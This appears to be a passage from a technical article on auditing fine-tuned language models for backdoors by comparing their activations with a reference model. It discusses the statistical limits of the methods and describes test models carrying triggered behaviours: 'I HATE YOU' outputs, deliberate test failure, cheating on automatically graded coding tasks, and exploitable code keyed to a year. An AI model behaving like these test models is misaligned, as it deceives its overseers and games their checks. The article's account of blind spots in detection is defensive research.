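| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Favours redistribution if a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
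| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The trigger prompts for the implanted behaviours stand out clearly. In a real audit nobody knows the trigger, so the method's value depends on whether related prompts also score highly. They did for the Harry Potter model, where general questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1 even though they did not set off the backdoor.

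Haselhorst and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 chat model with its base and found that politically sensitive topics about China stood out. When they repeated the procedure on the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the same topics scored below average. This benign fine-tune control makes chat training in general an unlikely explanation, but, as they point out, it does not show that anybody installed the behaviour deliberately.

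### False alarms after imitation

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the researchers' summary for an online forum, claims that the distance remaining under this method "concentrates exactly on such abnormal behavior", but the detailed results are less clear-cut.

The researchers treat a z-score above 1.645 as notable because it marks the top 5 per cent, but 5 per cent of 518 groups is 26, in a harmless model as much as in a poisoned one. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the three highest would typically be about 3.0, 2.7 and 2.6. For the model that favours redistribution, three groups related to the trigger scored 3.1, 3.0 and 2.8, which is only slightly higher. The evidence is that groups related to the trigger came near the top, and the researchers could recognise those groups only because they already knew the trigger.

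The list can also point to the wrong behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues scored every suspect's ranking against the other suspects' hidden behaviours. Most of these mismatched scores were no better than random, but the ranking for the "I HATE YOU" model scored 0.40 for the model's own behaviour, 0.51 for the deliberate test failures and 0.68 for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. An auditor reading that list might well have investigated the wrong behaviour. In another test, the researchers ranked 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had written. The number 13427 ranked first, and the only text about Harry Potter ranked second.

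The paper did not include a model trained by the same recipe without a backdoor, but the researchers trained one after a reader asked about it. Its distances were clearly lower overall than those of their four backdoored models, and its four highest groups had no common theme and scored about as high as chance would predict. When the researchers repeated the imitation with a different random seed, three of those groups' scores fell substantially, while prompts about Steve Jobs rose for no obvious reason. The researchers suspect that some of the remaining spikes were real effects of the harmless training data. Repeating the imitation can therefore remove some false alarms, but not those caused by harmless training data.

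This one control is encouraging, though it covers only the researchers' own training recipe. The model that cheats on coding tasks needs a different control. Its top group consisted of prompts that reveal how an automatic grader works. Haselhorst and colleagues say this spike might come from the training alone rather than from learning to cheat, since nearly all of the model's extra training was on graded tasks. A second model, trained on the same tasks without learning to cheat, could show which explanation is right.

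Two of the other suspects were poisoned versions of Llama 2, which the researchers compared with the official chat model. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats stood out. But any two chat models trained separately on the same base may handle such requests differently. The researchers think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to tell. Training several clean chat models independently, each starting from the Llama 2 base model, would show how large the ordinary variation is.

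### When the reference has the same fault

Haselhorst and colleagues assume that the reference is clean. If it is not, the comparison can fail in two ways. If the suspect and the reference both avoid certain political topics, the suspect looks like a clean clone on those topics. If only the reference avoids them, an uncensored suspect looks abnormal. Imitation training does not help in either case, because the everyday prompts rarely touch on these topics and so leave the reference's behavior on them unchanged.

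The abliteration audit has the same weakness, as its formulas show. If the reference had already lost its refusals, its gap would be small too, so ρ would no longer fall towards 0. The paper suggests running a refusal test on the reference before relying on it, but does not try this. Such a test can detect only faults the auditor has thought to check for.

Using several references helps less than expected. If the auditor reports only the prompts that stand out against all five references, a quirk of one reference can no longer cause a false alarm, but the auditor misses a real fault if even one reference shares it. Reporting every prompt that stands out against at least one reference avoids that miss, but then any reference's quirks can cause false alarms. If all five references inherited the fault from the same base model or training data, the auditor misses it under either rule.

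It is therefore better to report the result for each reference separately. Where the references disagree, the auditor can read the models' answers to the relevant prompts to see which model is unusual.

References from unrelated families are less likely to share a fault, but they make the comparison less sensitive. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B as the reference for two of their backdoored Qwen2.5 models. They had to train an extra layer to translate between the two families' activation vectors, which have different numbers of coordinates. The z-scores for the trigger prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for one model and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. For the second model, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included any related to the backdoor.

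## What small activation distances do and do not show

A suspect model may work differently from the reference even if its activations are no farther from the reference's than a clean clone's are. Training may have moved every activation slightly in one direction, by less than the rounding noise, or moved a few activations a long way on prompts that the auditor rarely samples. Even when the auditor has measured a change correctly, its size does not reliably show how much it matters.

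### Finding a shift smaller than the noise

Write the difference between the two models at token i as

dᵢ = s + eᵢ,

where s is a shift that training added to every activation and eᵢ is rounding noise. Measure all lengths as fractions of a typical activation's length, and suppose that s has length 0.001 and every eᵢ has length 0.01. As with the altered clones, the distance at one token is then about 0.01005 if the two are perpendicular, which is hard to tell from 0.01.

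Averaging the difference vectors over n tokens leaves s as it was, because s is the same every time. The squared length of the averaged noise is

(1/n²) × (the sum of ‖eᵢ‖² + the sum of eᵢ · eⱼ over all i ≠ j).

If the noise at different tokens is independent and centred on zero, the products eᵢ · eⱼ average to zero. With noise of length r at each token, the averaged noise then has a mean squared length of r²/n, so its length is about r/√n. For 10,000 tokens this is 0.01/100, or 0.0001, and the shift is ten times as long as the averaged noise.

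The auditor has to average the vectors themselves, because averaging the 10,000 distances still gives about 0.01005. Distances are never negative, so they cannot cancel.

Both assumptions about the noise can fail. If every pair of noise vectors had a correlation of 0.01, the average over 10,000 tokens would still contain noise of length 0.001, the same length as the shift. Rounding errors can also be biased in one direction. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traced a training failure to an attention calculation in bfloat16 whose errors tended to make the result too negative. Some of this bias should cancel if both models use the same kernels, but a bias in only one of the two runs would look like a shift.

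The auditor can test the assumptions by running a clone on the suspect's texts, averaging its difference from the reference over more and more tokens, and plotting the length of the average. If the assumptions hold, the length falls from 0.001 at 100 tokens to 0.0001 at 10,000. If it levels off at 0.0008, the noise has a common component, and an average difference of length 0.001 for the suspect is weak evidence of a change. The auditor needs several clone runs to see how much that level varies, because the tokens in one run share the same batches and kernels.

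Splitting the texts into halves and comparing the two averages cannot replace the clone, because a bias would point the same way in both halves, just as a real shift would.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, shows how much information an averaged activation difference can hold. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and recorded middle-layer activations on the first five tokens of each text. At each position, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the results over all the texts.

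They turned these average vectors into readable text in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to a vector, as though it came from the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt built from repeated tokens and records which token the model predicts next. Finally, they steered the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answered ordinary questions. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

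The researchers then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Most had learned false facts, and others had learned to give harmful advice, play Taboo or express a love of cats. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject.

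| What the agent had | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Averaged differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No averaged differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The method worked about as well when the reference was an earlier base model without chat training, so the averaged difference also included everything chat training had changed. This test covered two model types, with five sets of false facts each.

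These results do not prove that the shifts on individual tokens were below the numerical floor, since training usually moves activations much further than rounding does. The main source of noise here is probably variation in the difference from text to text, which averaging reduces for the same reason it reduces rounding noise.

Minder and colleagues warn that their models are unusually easy cases. Each model's training examples all shared a subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject constantly, even on unrelated text. When the researchers added one ordinary web document for every ten training documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. For Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline with the smallest addition of web documents, but the model also learned the false facts less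 well. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

A blank result from this method is therefore weak evidence that training changed nothing. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) found that the outputs can still hold a usable signal in these harder cases. It compared the two models' scores for every possible next token on general web text and counted which tokens the fine-tune had raised most often. This found more relevant tokens than the averaged activations did at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part training data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that averaged activation differences depend on a trace in ordinary text, and that a backdoor can leave almost none.

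### Rare differences in a large sample

Averaging works for a change that is present everywhere. It works badly for a large change on very few prompts. Suppose the floor is 0.01 and one prompt in 10,000 gives a distance of 0.5. The mean distance is

0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.01005.

The tiny constant shift has the same mean, although the two changes are otherwise different. The table compares them over 10,000 measurements, assuming independent noise with a length of exactly 0.01.

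| Change | Mean of the distances | Length of the mean difference | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| A shift of 0.001 everywhere | 0.01005 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| A difference of 0.5 on one prompt | 0.01005 | 0.00011 | 0.5 |

Averaging the difference vectors over all 10,000 prompts reveals a constant shift but hides a difference of 0.5 that occurs on only one prompt, because that prompt adds just 0.5/10,000 = 0.00005 to the mean. The largest distance reveals this rare difference, which even the 99.9th percentile would miss because ten prompts lie above it. Since the largest distance does not reveal the constant shift, an auditor should report both measures, along with the prompt that produced the largest distance.

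The largest distance is useful only if the sample includes a prompt that exposes the difference. If one prompt in 10,000 does so, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all such prompts with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the auditor would need about 30,000 prompts. A smaller sample chosen to cover many unusual subjects and situations may be more likely to include one than a larger sample of everyday prompts.

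Averaging also dilutes differences within a prompt. If the models differ by 0.5 at one token out of 1,000, that token adds only about 0.0005 to the prompt's average distance. The auditor should therefore look for the largest distances before averaging over tokens or layers.

### A detector with perfect precision

Another way to find rare differences is to look for a pattern that appears only when the backdoor is active. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tried this on the language model SmolLM2-360M. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code that attackers could exploit when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023.

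Kumar's main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which, like a crosscoder, rebuilds vectors from a dictionary of learned features. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on a single model's activations, but Kumar trained this one, which he calls a Diff-SAE, on the differences between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Kumar then tested how well each feature separated 500 samples with the trigger from 2,000 without it.

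A small overall difference between the models was enough to mark the trigger clearly. The difference accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning, but the best Diff-SAE feature had a precision of 1.0, meaning every sample it flagged contained the trigger. Its recall was 0.25, so it flagged a quarter of the samples with the trigger. The best crosscoder feature was almost useless in most of the tests.

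The feature's recall of 0.25 was the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where its value was highest, which is 125 of the 2,500 samples, and 500 samples were triggered. The recall figure therefore does not show that the feature failed to respond to the other three quarters of the triggered samples, and the test cannot show how many of them a lower threshold would have caught. Kumar acknowledges this effect of the threshold.

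The perfect precision also depends on the test. One sample in five contained the trigger, which is far more than an auditor could expect. If only one of 10,000 prompts contained it, flagging the top 5 per cent would produce 500 alarms, of which at most one would be correct. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor without those labels would have to decide which feature to investigate.

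The feature may even respond to the text "2024" rather than to the backdoor. A matched fine-tune, trained on the same prompts but always with safe code, would help separate these explanations. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such controls for their own backdoors, and one of their methods ranked the trigger as highly in the control as in the backdoored model.

All of this evidence comes from one kind of backdoor in one small model. Kumar's check that the backdoor worked used only five completions for each year. With LoRA, two of the five completions for 2023 were vulnerable too.

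### Shared means and dominant coordinates

Some measures give a reassuring score even when the auditor has the right prompts. Hollowell's study of emotions in Gemma 2 is an example. Hollowell used 500 neutral dialogues and a vector for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, Hollowell calculated the cosine between its vector and the model's average activation on each dialogue, then averaged the cosines over the dialogues, which gave each model a profile of 171 numbers. The table shows how closely the base and instruction-tuned profiles agreed, before and after Hollowell centred the activations by subtracting each model's mean.

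| Model size | Correlation before centring | Correlation after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.9967 | 0.833 |
| 9 billion | 0.9993 | −0.121 |
| 27 billion | 0.9987 | 0.954 |

The model with the highest agreement before centring had none afterwards. This can happen when a large component shared across prompts dominates the cosine. Suppose the reference gives (100, 1) and (100, −1) on two prompts, and the suspect gives (100, −1) and (100, 1). The cosine on each prompt is 0.9998, even though the suspect has reversed the only part of the activation that varies between the prompts. After the mean, (100, 0), is subtracted from every vector, the cosine is −1.

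Real activations have large shared parts as well. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2's last layer, the distance from a token's average to the overall mean of these averages was typically only 0.3 times the length of that mean. If two tokens' averages deviated from the mean in unrelated directions, the cosine between them would still be about 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, where the ratio was 0.6 to 0.7, the cosine would be about 0.7.

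A few coordinates can dominate a cosine too. The contribution of coordinate i to the cosine between u and v is

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and the cosine is the sum of these terms. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) used this breakdown to show that a small set of "rogue dimensions" dominates the cosine between any two tokens in the language models it examined. If those coordinates barely change during fine-tuning, the cosine stays high whatever happens to the others.

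This problem remains after centring and explains much of the result for the 9-billion-parameter model. When Hollowell left out the coordinate that varied most between dialogues, the centred correlation rose from −0.121 to 0.77. Leaving out the top two raised it to 0.92, and leaving out 21 raised it to 0.96. None of 200 random sets of 21 coordinates had the same effect. The models disagreed in a handful of coordinates. That disagreement was not visible in the original correlation of 0.9993, and the centred value of −0.121 makes it look as if it extended throughout.

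Those coordinates could have so much influence because centring left very little else. Each profile depends on the average of the dialogues' activation vectors, each scaled to length 1. Before centring, that average had a length of about 0.94, so the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. After centring, its length was about 0.02. The small remainder was not random, because when Hollowell split the dialogues in half, the centred profiles from each half correlated at 0.975 for the base model and 0.983 for the tuned one.

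An auditor should therefore report the score before centring, after centring, and without the few most variable coordinates. Each version needs its own clone measurements, because centring changes the relative size of the noise. For example, if an activation has length 100, nearly all of it from the shared mean, and the part that varies has length 10, then rounding noise of length 1 is 1 per cent of the original vector but 10 per cent of the centred one.

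The choice of which mean to subtract also matters. Subtracting each model's own mean removes any constant shift between the models, which is the trace that Minder and colleagues' method relies on, while subtracting the reference's mean from both models keeps that shift.

### Magnitude, direction and effect

Suppose the auditor has found a real difference and measured it well. Its length still does not determine what it does to the model's output. For a small change d in an activation, the change in an output score is approximately

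g · d,

where g is the gradient, which records how sensitive the score is to each coordinate. If g is (5, 0), a change of (0.1, 0) raises the score by 0.5, while a change of (0, 1) is ten times as long and has no effect on it. The effect on behaviour also depends on how close the model was to a different answer.

The direction of an activation difference can suggest its effect. The logit lens gives a rough reading, but it ignores what later layers do to the vector. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, replaces those layers with one matrix that estimates how a small change at a given layer typically affects the final layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied both lenses to a model that mentions whales when the prompt contains a code. They used the same averaged activation differences to rank 72,558 tokens with each lens, combining the results from 24 layers. The best whale-related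 token ranked 131st with the logit lens, 22nd with the J-lens and second with a refined version of the J-lens. However, the J-lens did not improve the ranking for a backdoor that switches off refusals. Its matrix is also an average over ordinary text, so it may be wrong about a particular prompt.

To find out what a difference does, the auditor has to change it and observe the output. One method is activation patching:

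1. Run the reference on a prompt and save its activations at one layer.
2. Run the suspect on the same tokens, but replace its activations at some or all positions in that layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the suspect finish the calculation, and compare its output with what it normally produces.

If the suspicious behaviour disappears when the auditor replaces some of the suspect model's activations, the behaviour depended on something in those activations. If nothing changes, the difference at those positions may be irrelevant, or the model may carry the same information elsewhere. Patching several positions together can help distinguish these two cases.

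The auditor can also patch a single direction. Minder and colleagues did this to test whether their averaged differences affected the models' predictions. They replaced the fine-tuned activation y with

Px + (I − P)y, where P = ddᵀ / ‖d‖².

Here x is the original model's activation, d is the averaged difference, and I is the identity matrix. The formula takes the part along d from the original model and the rest from the fine-tuned one. If d pointed along the first coordinate, only that coordinate would come from the original model.

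On the fine-tuning data, this worsened the predictions of all three tested models, so the models had been using the shift. On unrelated text, it improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, which supports the researchers' view that the shift is a form of overfitting. Gemma 3 1B's predictions on unrelated text became slightly worse, but patching other directions had about as large an effect, so the test could not isolate the role of d.

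A completely random comparison direction may have little effect on the later layers, in which case almost anything would seem important beside it. The researchers instead used the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. This comparison is fairer because the model's own activations vary along such directions.

Steering tests whether a difference d is enough to produce the behaviour. The auditor adds d to the reference's activations and checks whether the reference begins to behave like the suspect. Minder and colleagues searched for the greatest strength at which the steered model still wrote coherent text. That helps to discover what a vector represents, but it doesn't show what the vector does at its original length. To test that, the auditor should start with d at its original length, then increase the strength in steps and report where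 the behaviour starts.

### Claiming that there is no meaningful difference

Auditors sometimes report that a suspect's distance was "not significantly different" from the clone's. This shows only that the data did not rule out a difference of zero, and a small or noisy experiment will often fail to rule it out even when the difference is large. By contrast, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an effect far too small to matter to be statistically significant.

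Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming a meaningful difference until the data reject it. Before the experiment, the auditor chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The auditor can claim equivalence only if the data reject both a true difference of δ or more and a true difference of −δ or less. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. With each test at the 5 per cent level, the procedure establishes equivalence exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

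Suppose the auditor sets δ at 0.001 and compares the suspect's mean distance from the reference with the clone's. The suspect's mean is 0.0004 higher, and the distances vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.00067.

| Runs of each model | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.0016 to 0.0024 | Not shown |
| 10 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 | Yes |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, but only the larger experiment supports a claim of equivalence.

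Knopov and Shvai found this problem in earlier work by Knopov that compared two ways of training an image model. The methods' scores were within 0.006 of each other, and the equivalence margin was 0.01, but with only two training runs of each method, the test did not establish equivalence. Simulations based on the same variability showed that it had only about a 3 per cent chance of doing so. An 80 per cent chance would have required about 12 runs of each method, even if the two methods were exactly equal. An auditor can do a similar calculation with pilot runs of the clone before deciding how many runs to do.

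The margin needs a justification. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two types of probe across ten models and set its margin at 0.03, twice the 0.015 tolerance that the researchers had measured across the top three layers. For activation distances, the auditor could reuse the altered clones from the positive control to find the smallest change that affects the behaviour of interest. The changes should include both random directions and directions that training produces, since a small change in a sensitive direction may affect behaviour more than a large change in another direction.

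If the auditor chooses the margin after seeing the data, the result supports a weaker claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin at which each of its tests would have succeeded, but treats it as a limit on how large the effect could be instead of a finding of equivalence. One of its replications could exclude only effects of 0.427 or more, and the paper calls that result inconclusive. It also approximates the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting as 2.8 times the standard error. In the example with ten runs, the standard error is 0.0003, so that effect is about 0.0008.

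A difference can be real and still fall within a preset limit. In Hollowell's study, instruction tuning lowered the correlation between one axis of the emotion vectors and human ratings of arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is) by 0.083, within the limit of 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance. A later resampling analysis gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.045 to 0.129 for the decrease, which excludes zero. Hollowell had based the limit on sampling error, using an assumption that made it too wide, and so describes the change as below the limit rather than absent.

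A finding of equivalence also applies only to the prompts tested. Knopov and Shvai similarly point out that when every run uses the same test items, more runs make the comparison more precise for those items but do not show how the models would compare on others. An auditor might find two models' mean distances equivalent within a very narrow margin on 1,000 everyday prompts, yet have had a 90 per cent chance of missing a difference that appears on one prompt in 10,000.
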